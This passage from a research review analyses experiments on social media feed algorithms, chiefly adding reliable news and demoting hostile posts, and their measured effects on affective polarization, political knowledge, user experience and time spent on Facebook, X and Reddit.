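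The two Jigsaw algorithms differ only in the penalties, so comparing them is the fairest test of demotion within the Challenge. Adding the penalties increased the estimated reduction by 0.027 SD. If the penalties had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two algorithms statistically.

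The arms also differed in ways unrelated to adding or demoting. The Jigsaw algorithms started on 6 September, so most of their users had more than seven weeks of changed feeds before the election survey, compared with one to four and a half weeks for Add News. A fault in Challenging Stereotypes showed people old posts from about 12 to 28 January, which overlapped with the last survey. Even with perfectly precise estimates, the Challenge would have ranked five particular programs rather than five general methods.

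An experiment would need about 14,500 participants in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 SD between two algorithms. That is ten times as many as Add News had.

### Moving hostile posts down, or adding more of them

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X that tested the effect of hostile posts more directly. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

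A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased treatment of facts that favor the other side. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed anything, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser in the summer of 2024, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. For three days a browser extension left their feeds alone. For the next seven it changed them in one of two trials, each with its own control group:

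- In the first trial, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down.
- In the second, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

Each hostile post dropped by its position times its number of hostile features times ten, so a post in third place with five features fell 150 places. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day and the median participant 94, so few people scrolled far enough to see it. Participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. For most of them the effect was close to removal, although co-author Chenyan Jia, citing concerns about censorship, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything".

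Both trials measured how warmly people felt toward the other party on the 0-to-100 thermometer, once in a survey after the experiment and repeatedly through short questions in the feed:

| Change | Survey afterward | 95% interval | Questions in the feed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 | +3.24 degrees | 1.21 to 5.27 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 | −2.56 degrees | −4.53 to −0.59 |

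Each result from the later survey is only just significant. But the two trials used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as Piccardi and colleagues had predicted, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. While using the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw extra ones. These changes had disappeared by the final survey.

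Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting hostile posts on X warmed people's feelings toward the other party by 2.1 degrees. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the 1.5 degrees from their own five algorithms, but their figure is a change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties' voters. If about half of that change came from warmer feelings toward the other side, their algorithms warmed people by roughly 0.7 degrees, about a third as much as the demotion on X.

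This doesn't mean that demotion is three times as effective. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X on screen for an average of 44 minutes a day (median 19), while those in the Challenge spent eight or nine minutes a day on all three sites combined. The experiment on X also lasted only a week and had no follow-up, so its effect might have shrunk if it had run for three months, as Add News did.

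In the trial with extra hostile posts, the extension inserted an average of only 11 posts a day, and people became colder toward the other party. The loss of the posts that these pushed down is an unlikely explanation, because roughly nine in ten of them would not have been hostile. A few added posts can evidently change how people feel about their opponents, but hostile posts may cool those feelings more easily than news reports warm them.

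### Why bigger changes to the feed had no effect

Other experiments changed far more of what people saw but found no significant effect on affective polarization. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced consenting users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 election. These users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. They also spent much less time on both. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports no significant change in affective polarization, opinions on issues or political knowledge.

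This result is weak evidence against demoting hostile posts. The extra political and untrustworthy content could have offset any benefit from less incivility on Facebook. The people who left the platform earlier each day also saw less of the new feed.

In a companion trial, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*). People saw substantially less political news and clicked on partisan news less often, but their polarization did not change detectably.

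The trial did almost the reverse of Add News. It removed news that other users had chosen to reshare, including stories from untrustworthy sources, while Add News inserted posts from outlets rated as reliable. If any kind of news reduced polarization, removing news should have increased it. The two results are compatible if which news people see matters more than how much they see.

In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues came close to testing a mild version of both remedies. They randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. The chronological feed contained more news and fewer posts from political activists (21.5% instead of 27.3%). Yet switching to it from the algorithmic feed changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by only 0.002 SD, and switching the other way changed it by −0.004 SD. The margin of error is roughly 0.03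 SD in each case, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the average in the Challenge.

The same feeds did change opinions. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of views on policies and current events, and more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off did not become less conservative. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that they kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, so their feeds still contained much of the content that had influenced them.

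Hostile posts seem to affect readers in the moment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected tweets that were more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. But these reactions to individual tweets may not build up into lasting dislike that a survey can detect weeks later.

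Another explanation for the null results, from Piccardi and colleagues, is that switching to a chronological feed is too blunt a change. It leaves in place insults from accounts people follow, whereas the team's own extension hid nine-tenths of hostile posts and left everything else in order. The same argument could explain why demoting like-minded sources on Facebook had no measurable effect, since that rule moved friends' holiday photos down along with their political attacks. Demoting hostile posts therefore seems more promising than demoting everything from a certain kind of source.

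### Adding news also pushes posts out of sight

Suppose someone reads 20 posts on each visit. If 15% of the feed is inserted news, they read three news posts and 17 from the platform's usual feed. They miss the three posts that would have been 18th, 19th and 20th.

People in the Add News arm had to scroll on to the 23rd post to avoid missing anything. They probably didn't scroll much longer to make up for the extra posts, since they spent almost exactly as much time on the three sites as the control group (0.03 minutes a day less, with a standard error of 0.17).

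Figures from X allow a rough estimate of how much this displacement could matter. If 10.6% of posts on X are hostile, a reader of 20 posts normally sees about 2.1 hostile ones. If news replaces three of the 20 posts, the reader sees about 17 × 0.106 = 1.8, or 15% fewer. Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts by 91% and warmed people's feelings by 2.11 degrees. If the effect is proportional, a 15% cut would warm them by 2.11 × 15 ÷ 91 = 0.35 degrees.

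If half of the roughly 1.5-degree effect of Add News came from warmer feelings toward the other side, that warming was about 0.75 degrees, and displacement could explain nearly half of it. But given the confidence interval from the X experiment, the displacement estimate ranges from almost zero to 0.7 degrees, so it could explain anywhere from almost none of the warming to almost all of it.

The true share is probably toward the lower end. The Challenge's participants spent much less time on social media than those on X, and Add News could insert at most 15% news. The posts that people missed were also the last ones they would have reached, which are milder than average if ranking by engagement puts divisive posts near the top.

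The two replacement algorithms also provide weak evidence that displacement is not the main explanation. They removed political posts outright, including many hostile ones, so they should have done at least as well as Add News if losing such posts were enough. Their estimated effects were smaller, but the differences could be due to chance, and both algorithms replaced the removed posts with other political posts.

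Stray and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Add News removed posts. To explain why people in the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes arms reported worse experiences, they write that these algorithms "replace political content" with posts from accounts that users do not follow. In their supplement, however, they write that Add News replaced or deleted no posts, and they plot the number of deleted posts as a flat line. The supplement is probably right, because it is the more detailed technical record. The statement about replacement fits Challenging Stereotypes, but it is true of Add News only in the sense that users who stopped scrolling missed some posts, political or not.

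### How to separate the news from the displacement

The Challenge's existing data could provide a first check on whether adding news worked by displacing toxic posts. The extension recorded what participants saw, and Stray and colleagues plan to report the average toxicity of those posts in a companion study. If people in the Add News arm saw as many toxic posts a day as the control group, displacement cannot explain the result. This check requires counting toxic posts, because adding polite news lowers a feed's average toxicity even if the user sees just as many insults.

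A new experiment could separate the effect of the news from the effect of displacing other posts by including an additional control group, whose feeds receive the same number of non-news posts in the same positions. These posts might come from museums, sports clubs and gardening pages that the user does not follow. Comparing this group with people whose feeds are unchanged would show the effect of displacement, and comparing it with people who receive added news would show the effect of the news itself. For example, if polarization fell by 0.01 SD with the non-news posts and by 0.04 SD with news, the news itself would account for 0.03 SD.

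Gardening posts are an imperfect placebo because they may cheer people up or keep them scrolling longer than news does. The researchers would need to check that both groups missed about the same number of the platform's posts. If the effects of the two kinds of inserted post differed by only 0.02 SD, each group would again need about 14,500 people.

No arm of the Challenge combined added news with demotion of hostile posts. Researchers could test the combination by randomly assigning people to one of four feeds: unchanged, with added news, with hostile posts moved down, or with both changes. If the two methods work independently, the combined feed should reduce polarization by about the sum of their separate effects. If Add News worked mainly by pushing hostile posts out of sight, adding news should make little difference once those posts have already been moved down.

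## Why would added news change feelings without adding knowledge?

People may come to dislike the other party less without learning the kind of facts a news quiz covers. After Levy offered people news from the other side, their answers suggested they found the other party easier to understand, though he did not directly test whether they had learned its arguments. It is less clear why Add News reduced polarization. Its users did not report more empathy for the other side, and the experiment's news quiz was a poor test of whether they had learned anything.

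The designers built Add News to inform people, but its users' quiz scores fell by 0.089 SD relative to the control group (standard error 0.066), a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Stray and colleagues call the lack of improvement surprising.

### A quiz on five headlines

In each survey, participants saw five political headlines and judged whether each event had happened in the last month, answering true, false or unsure. The researchers took the headlines from the top stories on Google News in the previous two weeks and altered two or three to make them false. In the latest set, the true headlines included the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines plane and Mike Johnson's re-election as House speaker. One false headline was that Donald Trump had won his appeal against E. Jean Carroll.

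These were some of the biggest stories in the country, so many participants would have heard about them on television or from friends. Few of the added posts can have covered them. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, participants on X viewed about 3.6 posts a minute. At that rate, someone in the Challenge who spent eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites would have seen about 30 posts a day, at most four or five of them from Add News. Over two weeks, that is at most about 60 Add News posts. If one in 50 of those was about any of the five events, that person would have seen roughly one post about them.

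If that post taught one person in ten the answer to one question, the average score would rise by 0.1 headlines, or about 0.1 SD if the standard deviation is one headline. With a standard error of 0.066, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that improvement.

Any improvement in knowledge could be larger than the tiny one at the top of the 95% interval, which runs from −0.218 to 0.040. Reliable news is unlikely to make people less informed, so chance probably pushed both the estimate and the top of the interval down.

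The quiz was also much noisier than the polarization index, with a standard error about four times as large (0.066 compared with 0.017). People's feelings toward the parties are fairly stable, so comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones removes most of the variation. Quiz scores are less stable because the headlines change every time and people guess. Measuring knowledge as precisely as polarization would have required about 15 times as many participants.

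The quiz before the election may not have measured any effect of Add News. Stray and colleagues list 11 sets of headlines, including some from September 2024 and one from around New Year, but none from October. If the pre-election survey used a September set, its questions covered events from before Add News started on 5 October. However, the list may be incomplete.

Across all five algorithms, quiz scores fell by 0.147 SD among non-Democrats, while Democrats' scores rose slightly. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the algorithms may not have caused it. If the statistical model assumed that the quiz's difficulty changed by the same amount for everyone, later headlines that happened to be easier for Democrats would produce the same pattern.

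### Do people take in news they did not look for?

*How incidental and intentional news exposure in social media* cites a meta-study that found no effect of overall social media use on objective political knowledge. One proposed reason is that most posts are "snack news", which conveys little information. Another is that people see so much news that they start avoiding it. Both could apply to Add News, whose users could read a headline and scroll on. But overall social media use includes much more than news, so the meta-study doesn't show that people learn nothing from posts by reliable outlets.

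Altay and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. The treatment group followed news organisations, while the control group followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. People who followed the news learned more about current affairs, became better at telling true stories from false ones and trusted the news more. They did not feel better informed, which suggests people can learn from such posts without noticing.

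The researchers also measured feelings toward political opponents (affective polarization) and found no significant effect, even though knowledge rose. This is roughly the opposite of the Add News result. If learning about current events were what makes people less hostile, knowledge and feelings should have changed together.

The experiment could easily have missed a small change in feelings, though. If the two groups were equally large and everyone answered both surveys, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 0.034 SD. It would detect an effect as large as Add News's only about one time in four, or somewhat more often after adjusting for people's initial feelings. Two weeks may also be too short to change feelings, and feelings between parties may respond differently in countries with more than two large parties.

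Members of the team that built Add News had also tried other ways of getting news to people. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week experiment with 28,457 Twitter users. Automated accounts replied to people who tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle. The replies linked to a relevant section of a reliable news site and encouraged them to follow the outlet. People who received replies followed more news accounts, but the effects were small and mostly limited to people who already tweeted about politics. The experiment measured what people did on Twitter, not what they learned or how they felt about political opponents.

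In *Nudging the recommendation algorithm increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) instead influenced the recommendation algorithm. For a month, they played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in the background on the computers of frequent YouTube users. YouTube then recommended more news, and people watched more of it. Encouraging users directly to watch news had no observable effect. The extra news did not detectably change the accuracy of people's beliefs or their affective polarization. But with 2,142 participants, this experiment too could have missed an effect as small as that of Add News.

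Changing what a platform shows therefore seems to get people to watch or read news more reliably than suggesting it to them. But of these experiments, only the one by Altay and colleagues shows that people learned from the news, and its participants had agreed to follow the accounts and receive notifications, while Add News users had agreed to neither.

### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations could account for less hostility, and each predicts some other change that a survey could look for:

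| Why hostility might fall | What else should change |
|---|---|
| People learn facts about current events | They score higher on news quizzes |
| They correct an exaggerated picture of their opponents | They think the other party is less extreme or less violent |
| They learn the other party's reasons | They find its point of view easier to understand and feel warmer toward it |
| They read criticism of their own party | They feel cooler toward their own party |
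| They see fewer hostile posts | They feel less angry while using the feed |

Levy tested most of these predictions in his subscription experiment.

### Facts, false pictures and criticism

To test the first explanation, Levy used eight questions about the news. Four were about whether people had heard of a person or event, such as Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen or the police shooting of Stephon Clark in Sacramento. The other four were about beliefs, such as whether the United States had recently started building a new wall on the Mexican border. He expected people to learn the answers to half of the questions from liberal outlets and the other half from conservative outlets.

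Only one of the eight expected effects was significant at the 5% level. People offered conservative outlets were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have heard of a speech in India in which Hillary Clinton suggested that many white women had voted the way their husbands did. With eight questions, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

Levy also checked whether the subscriptions had put these topics in people's feeds. Over eight weeks, people offered liberal outlets saw Cohen's name about 2.6 more times, and Clark's 1.2 more times, than the control group. People offered conservative outlets saw the Clinton speech mentioned only 0.08 more times, or about one extra mention for every 13 people. The only topic with a significant gain in knowledge was the one whose coverage in feeds increased least, so chance is a likely explanation for the gain.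 But exposure to the other topics did not increase much either, so people could have learned things the questions didn't cover from the hundreds of other stories the outlets published.

The second explanation is that people discovered their opponents were less extreme than they had thought. Levy asked participants where each party stood and calculated the distance from the participant's own initial ideology. The offers did not significantly change that distance. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is not conclusive because the question was about parties rather than their voters. Someone could learn that most Republican voters are fairly moderate and still place the Republican Party just as far to the right.

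The Challenge's survey questions about voters covered only violence. Neither Add News nor Challenging Stereotypes, the algorithm designed to correct exaggerated beliefs, reduced people's belief that the other side supports violence. No published result shows whether Add News changed how extreme people thought the other party's voters were on issues such as immigration or taxes.

The only clear change in Levy's study was that people offered other-side news felt better about the other side. Partisan outlets' criticism of the opposing party is a poor explanation for this result. If that criticism drove the effect, liberals who read conservative news should feel worse about Democrats, and liberals who read liberal news should feel worse about Republicans. But other-side outlets changed people's attitude toward their own party by only 0.001 SD, and own-side outlets changed their attitude toward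 the opposing party by only −0.003 SD, each with a standard error of 0.014.

Levy also considered whether other-side news had weakened people's party identification, but found no significant change. People are unlikely to have given friendlier answers just to please the researcher, because two months had passed and only 40% of those who had received an offer said they remembered whether they had liked a page and which ones.

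### Understanding a position without sharing it

Levy's own explanation is that people learned why the other party holds its views. In his model, a person has beliefs about what a policy would do and gives each belief a weight according to how much they care about that consequence:

opinion = sum of (weight × belief)

People then judge a party by comparing its actual position with the position they think it should take. That might be their own position, in which case they dislike any party that disagrees with them. Or it might be the position they would expect from a party with those priorities, given their own beliefs about the policy.

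Suppose Dana, the Democrat from the earlier example, supports a climate bill. Dana cares only about emissions, while the Republican Party cares only about prices. Each of Dana's beliefs about the bill is scored on an invented scale from −10, the strongest reason to oppose it, to +10, the strongest reason to support it. Dana believes the bill would greatly reduce emissions (+8) and slightly reduce prices (+2). Then Dana reads in a conservative newspaper that the bill would raise electricity prices, and the score for the belief about prices falls to −4.

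| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's opinion of the bill (emissions only) | +8 | +8 |
| Position Dana expects of Republicans (prices only) | +2 | −4 |
| Republicans' actual position | −5 | −5 |
| Distance from Dana's opinion | 13 | 13 |
| Distance from the position Dana expects | 7 | 1 |

At first, Dana thinks that even people who care only about prices should support the bill, so the Republicans' opposition looks corrupt or spiteful. After reading the article, Dana supports the bill as strongly as before but can see why someone with other priorities would oppose it. If Dana judges parties by the second standard, Dana becomes less hostile to the Republicans without changing opinion on the bill.

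This would explain why feelings changed in the experiment but opinions did not. It would also explain the results on knowledge, because a quiz about Michael Cohen would not measure what Dana has learned.

The example unrealistically assumes that Dana doesn't care about prices, but the argument still works if Dana cares a little. With a weight of 10% on prices and 90% on emissions, Dana's opinion would fall only from 7.4 to 6.8, while the distance from the expected position would still shrink from 7 to 1.

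Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Partisan outlets cover different concerns. For every post that mentioned the environment or climate, conservative outlets in the experiment published 1.28 posts that mentioned the economy, while liberal outlets published 0.43. The model also predicts that other-side news will mainly improve feelings toward the other side, and it did. People offered other-side news were also more likely than those offered own-side news to say that something on social media had changed their views in the past two months.

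But Levy developed the model to explain his results, and he never asked people to state the other party's reasons. A slightly different explanation fits equally well. Dana might have known all along that the bill would raise prices, but assumed that Republicans opposed it to please oil companies. She would then have learned from the newspaper what Republicans care about, not what the bill would do. Levy thinks this less likely because he suspects that people usually know the other party's priorities, but he acknowledges that his experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

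### Does this explain Add News?

If Add News helped people understand the other party's reasons, they should have reported more empathy. Stray and colleagues asked whether people found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view, nearly the same question whose answers changed most in Levy's experiment. They also asked whether it was important to understand the other side by imagining its perspective. The estimate for Add News on the two questions combined suggests that any increase in empathy was probably small. However, agreement with the first question means less empathy and agreement with the second means more, so the combined estimate is meaningful only if the researchers reversed the scoring of one.

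Add News may also have provided fewer of the other party's arguments. Only a quarter of its pool came from outlets on the other side, whereas Levy's other-side offer included only such outlets. Moderate outlets can report both parties' reasons, but many of their stories are about accidents, court cases or who is ahead in the polls.

Criticism of people's own party is a more plausible explanation here than in the subscription experiment. Reliable outlets report on the failings of both parties, which could explain why people seemed to feel less warmly toward their own party in the Challenge's pooled results. This assumes that the change was real and also occurred with Add News.

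Add News may also have worked partly by pushing hostile posts out of sight, which would require no learning. During the Challenge, people were asked in their feeds whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted, but too few answered to show whether any of the algorithms had changed this. Displacement can't explain Levy's result. His own-side offer added about twice as many posts to people's feeds as the other-side offer, so it should have pushed out more of the other posts, yet it did not reduce polarization.

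### How to find out what people learn

A better quiz would ask about stories that the algorithm could have shown to that user. The algorithm could choose 20 such stories in advance, show a random ten and hold back the rest. A later survey would ask about all 20. If the user recognised seven of the stories shown and five of those held back, the added posts would have taught them about two stories. Comparing each person's answers about the two sets would remove differences in how well informed people were to begin with, and what they had heard on television would affect both sets equally.

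The Challenge's surveys may already contain some evidence on whether people felt they were learning. In each survey, participants reported whether they had learned something useful or important on each platform in the past two weeks. Stray and colleagues report these answers only within a broader index of people's experiences, so a separate result for Add News would be informative.

To test Levy's explanation, researchers could ask participants why the other party opposes a certain bill, then have that party's supporters judge whether the answers are fair. But even if people who saw added news gave fairer answers and felt less hostile, their better understanding might not have reduced the hostility. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see either articles that explain the other party's positions or articles on subjects such as weather and sports, all from the same outlets on the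 other side. If hostility fell only among people who saw the explanations, that would be good evidence that learning the party's reasons reduces hostility. If it fell equally in both groups, seeing any news from the other side's outlets might be enough.

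## What would a platform gain and lose by adding news?

Add News made people's experience of social media slightly worse and reduced their time on Facebook by about 7%, although their total time on the three sites hardly changed. It also slightly reduced polarization, and a platform could in principle sustain that reduction by continuing to add news. The experiment was too short to test this, and it can't show how much larger the effect would be if every user had the same algorithm.

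### A slightly worse experience

In each survey, Stray and colleagues asked four questions about each platform, which they took from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey of people's experiences online. Over the past two weeks, had the participant:

- experienced a meaningful connection with others?
- learned something useful or important?
- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively?
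- seen content they would consider bad for the world?

The researchers combined the answers into an index on which a lower score means a worse experience. The index fell by 0.068 SD in the Add News arm (standard error 0.018), the largest fall among the five algorithms, and by 0.064 SD in the Challenging Stereotypes arm. The estimated falls for the other three ranged from 0.010 to 0.025 SD, and none was statistically significant.

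If the index were a single yes-or-no question that split people evenly, a fall of 0.068 SD would mean that about three people in a hundred switched to the worse answer. This is larger than the 0.044 SD fall in polarization, but not necessarily more important. A platform would have to weigh a worse two weeks on Facebook against slightly less dislike of the other party.

Stray and colleagues do not know why these two algorithms did worst. They cite research in which negative news led to negative emotions, and suggest that people may find it unpleasant to read things that contradict their beliefs. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds that it had no real chance to test the algorithms on users beforehand, and that more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer".

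In the Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report, 40% of respondents across 48 markets said they sometimes or often avoided the news, and the most common reason was that it worsened their mood. An algorithm that inserts news into their feeds overrides that choice unless they can switch it off.

Separate results for the four questions would help to show what went wrong. If the news upset people, more of them should report being negatively affected. If it pushed friends' posts out of sight, fewer should report meaningful connections. Answers to the question about content that is bad for the world are harder to interpret. Someone who has just read an accurate report about a bombing might answer yes because of the bombing itself, and a platform shouldn't count that answer against the report.

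Across all five algorithms, the index fell by about 0.05 SD among Democrats and by only 0.015 SD among everyone else. This difference may reflect the election rather than a stronger dislike of the new feeds among Democrats. Donald Trump won between the two follow-up surveys, and Democrats may have had a worse time on social media afterward whatever algorithm they had. The model for the surveys seems to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new feeds, so its estimates of the algorithms' effects could include the effect of the election.

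A feed can be made less hostile without becoming less pleasant. Around the same election, William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, to one of three feed algorithms. According to Northwestern IPR, a research institute that two of the researchers belong to, redesigned feeds amplified toxic content less and made the platform more enjoyable. In the Challenge, the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, with a much smaller estimated loss in experience (0.016 SD).

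### Less time on Facebook, more on X

The browser extension recorded how long people had each site open and active on their computers, and how often they liked, shared or otherwise engaged with posts. These are the effects of Add News per day:

| Measure | Average | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Facebook | 5.47 | −0.38 | −0.57 to −0.19 |
| Minutes on X | 2.95 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.37 |
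| Minutes on Reddit | 1.73 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Minutes on all three | 8.42 | −0.03 | −0.36 to 0.30 |
| Engagements on all three | 5.99 | −0.08 | −0.38 to 0.21 |

The increase on X is significant only at the 10% level. For time spent, the combined average and the combined effect are both smaller than the sums for the three sites. The researchers don't explain why, but they may have counted a minute only once if someone used two sites during it. Adding up the separate effects gives a loss of 0.23 minutes, or about 2%, compared with 0.03 minutes in the combined estimate.

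Stray and colleagues conclude from the results for all five algorithms that economic trade-offs "do not preclude healthier algorithms". That is reasonable for the three sites together, although the Add News data are also compatible with a 4% loss of time and a 6% loss of engagement. But no company owns all three sites, and Meta earns nothing when a Facebook user moves to X, so the figure that matters to Meta is the 7% loss on Facebook (interval roughly 4% to 10%).

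Some people may have moved from Facebook to X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the algorithms could start, the fall in Facebook time across all five arms almost disappeared. If people had just liked the new Facebook feed less, those who never used X should have cut back too. This check combines all the algorithms, so the result may not hold for Add News. The extension also could not record phone use, and some participants may have read their usual Facebook feed on their phones.

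The team says it doesn't know why time spent fell on Facebook and rose on X. Four of the five algorithms showed this pattern, including the two that only reordered posts, so news is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A small lasting effect or a large brief one

The 5.4-degree average for one-off treatments comes from *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025), which combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The paper measured animosity on a 101-point scale and found that the effect decayed within two weeks.

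Add News had an effect of about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer gap, by the rough conversion used earlier. Suppose a one-off treatment has an initial effect of 5.4 degrees that fades steadily to zero over 14 days. Its effect averages 2.7 degrees, for a total of 2.7 × 14 ≈ 38 degree-days. An algorithm with a constant effect of 1.5 degrees would reach that total in 25 days and match about 14 one-off treatments over a year. If Add News's true effect is closer to the average of the five algorithms, about 0.9 degrees, it would still match nearly nine.

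The algorithm would also reach more users than an opt-in video. If 5% of a platform's users agreed to watch a video that reduced their animosity by 5.4 degrees, the average reduction across all users would be only 0.27 degrees, even on the first day. About 28% would have to agree for the video to match the peak effect of Add News.

These calculations assume the two scales are equivalent. If the 101-point scale measures only feelings toward the other party, it should be compared only with the part of the Add News effect that came from warmer feelings toward opponents, perhaps half of it. The algorithm would then need about 50 days to match the effect of one treatment. A large effect lasting a few days could matter more than a small one lasting all year if those days come just before an election.

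Some of the effect of a brief treatment may also last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with an AI system, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Most of the added warmth toward Republicans was gone a week later. But across two follow-ups with 1,467 people combined, those who had discussed Republicans were still 0.12 SD warmer (95% interval 0.02 to 0.23). This effect is nearly three times the size of the Add News effect, though it comes from an exploratory analysis and may have faded further since.

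### Three months is a short test of "permanent"

The argument that a small effect is worthwhile depends on the effect lasting as long as the news stays in the feed. Stray and colleagues argue that users take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm, so the experiment probably captured the lasting effect. That figure comes from industry experience with how people respond to platform changes, and feelings about a political party may take longer to settle.

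The Add News estimate also relies heavily on the early weeks. Across the experiment, about 60% of the follow-up answers came from the survey before the election, when this algorithm had run for one to four and a half weeks. If the estimate is roughly an average weighted by answers, very different histories would produce the same result:

| History | Before the election (60%) | January (40%) | Average |
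|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.044 | −0.044 | −0.044 |
| Faded completely | −0.073 | 0 | −0.044 |
| Appeared late | 0 | −0.110 | −0.044 |

A platform would have good reason to adopt the algorithm in the first case, and even more reason in the third. In the second, it would accept a worse user experience for a benefit that disappears by January. The researchers could distinguish these cases, at least roughly, by publishing a separate estimate for each survey.

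Other evidence gives some reason to worry that the effects would fade. In Bowles and colleagues' experiment in Türkiye, the fall in polarization disappeared between the fourth and seventh months. The team's suggestion that the effects might compound also has little support. Holliday and colleagues tested whether several treatments in one sitting, or repeated "booster shots", worked better than one, and found no evidence of substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. But a feed can be useful without compounding effects, as long as it keeps working while it is on.

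### Would the effect be larger if everyone had it?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted its algorithms: the platform could change feeds on phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and creators would adapt to what the algorithms promote.

The argument about phones is the strongest for Add News. Participants did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so changing their feeds on all devices would show them up to 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 times as much added news. For someone who split their time equally between phone and computer, the amount would double. If the effect also doubled, it would rise from 1.5 degrees to 3. But the loss in user experience might double too, from 0.068 to about 0.14 SD. No published result shows whether people who saw more added news changed more.

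The second reason probably adds little. A fall of 1.5 degrees in a thermometer gap of 40 is about 4%. Piccardi and colleagues warmed people's feelings toward the other party by 2.1 degrees by hiding 91% of hostile posts. If the 4% fall in the gap led people to post 4% fewer hostile messages, feelings might warm by 2.1 × 4 ÷ 91, or about 0.09 degrees. The real figure could be higher if the algorithm calmed the people who post the most, but they might equally be the hardest to influence.

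More news in everyone's feed could also lead to more arguments. Add News changed posts but not the comments beneath them. On a whole platform, the same story would reach millions of Democrats and Republicans at once, and some would fight about it in the comments. An experiment with a few thousand scattered participants could not produce that effect.

Changed incentives would matter less for Add News than for the other algorithms. If a platform ranks posts by how constructive they are, politicians have a reason to write constructive posts. Under Add News, a listed outlet gained nothing by being fairer to the other side, though the topic matching might have rewarded it for writing about whatever was already popular. But outlets with a guaranteed place in people's feeds would have less need for provocative headlines.

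A smaller effect is also plausible. In Levy's experiment, about half of the people offered outlets from the other side turned them all down. On a real platform, such people could mute those outlets and keep the ones from their own side. The added news would then be unbalanced in the very feeds where balance might help.

Some users might get used to the news posts and scroll past them, and others would use the platform less. Lower use would barely weaken the effect, since a 7% fall in use means only about 7% less added news. Publicity could do more damage. Participants didn't know which algorithm they had, but a platform could hardly add news to millions of feeds without anyone noticing. Politicians might then attack its choice of outlets, and users who believed the politicians might see an ordinary news report as manipulation.

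Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change will probably require working on political elites and the incentives that drive conflict, rather than treating individuals. Olson (2025), in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, reports that they still consider genuine dialogue the most effective single tool, although it is hard to scale. Stray and colleagues reply that changing a platform's algorithm is itself a structural change. It could be, if it altered how politicians and journalists behave. But their experiment did not test this, because it changed individual participants' feeds while everyone else used the platform as before.

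### What platforms have done

Facebook once made a similar change for all users. In November 2020, *The New York Times* reported that the company had responded to false claims about the election by giving more weight to its internal quality scores for news publishers. This made outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Facebook called the change temporary and ended it in December. The change upranked existing posts and did not add any.

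No published study shows whether this boost affected polarization. The boost also makes the experiments that Meta and academic researchers ran on Facebook during the same months harder to interpret. For part of that time, the control groups' feeds also gave more weight to reliable publishers, so the comparison was not always with Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

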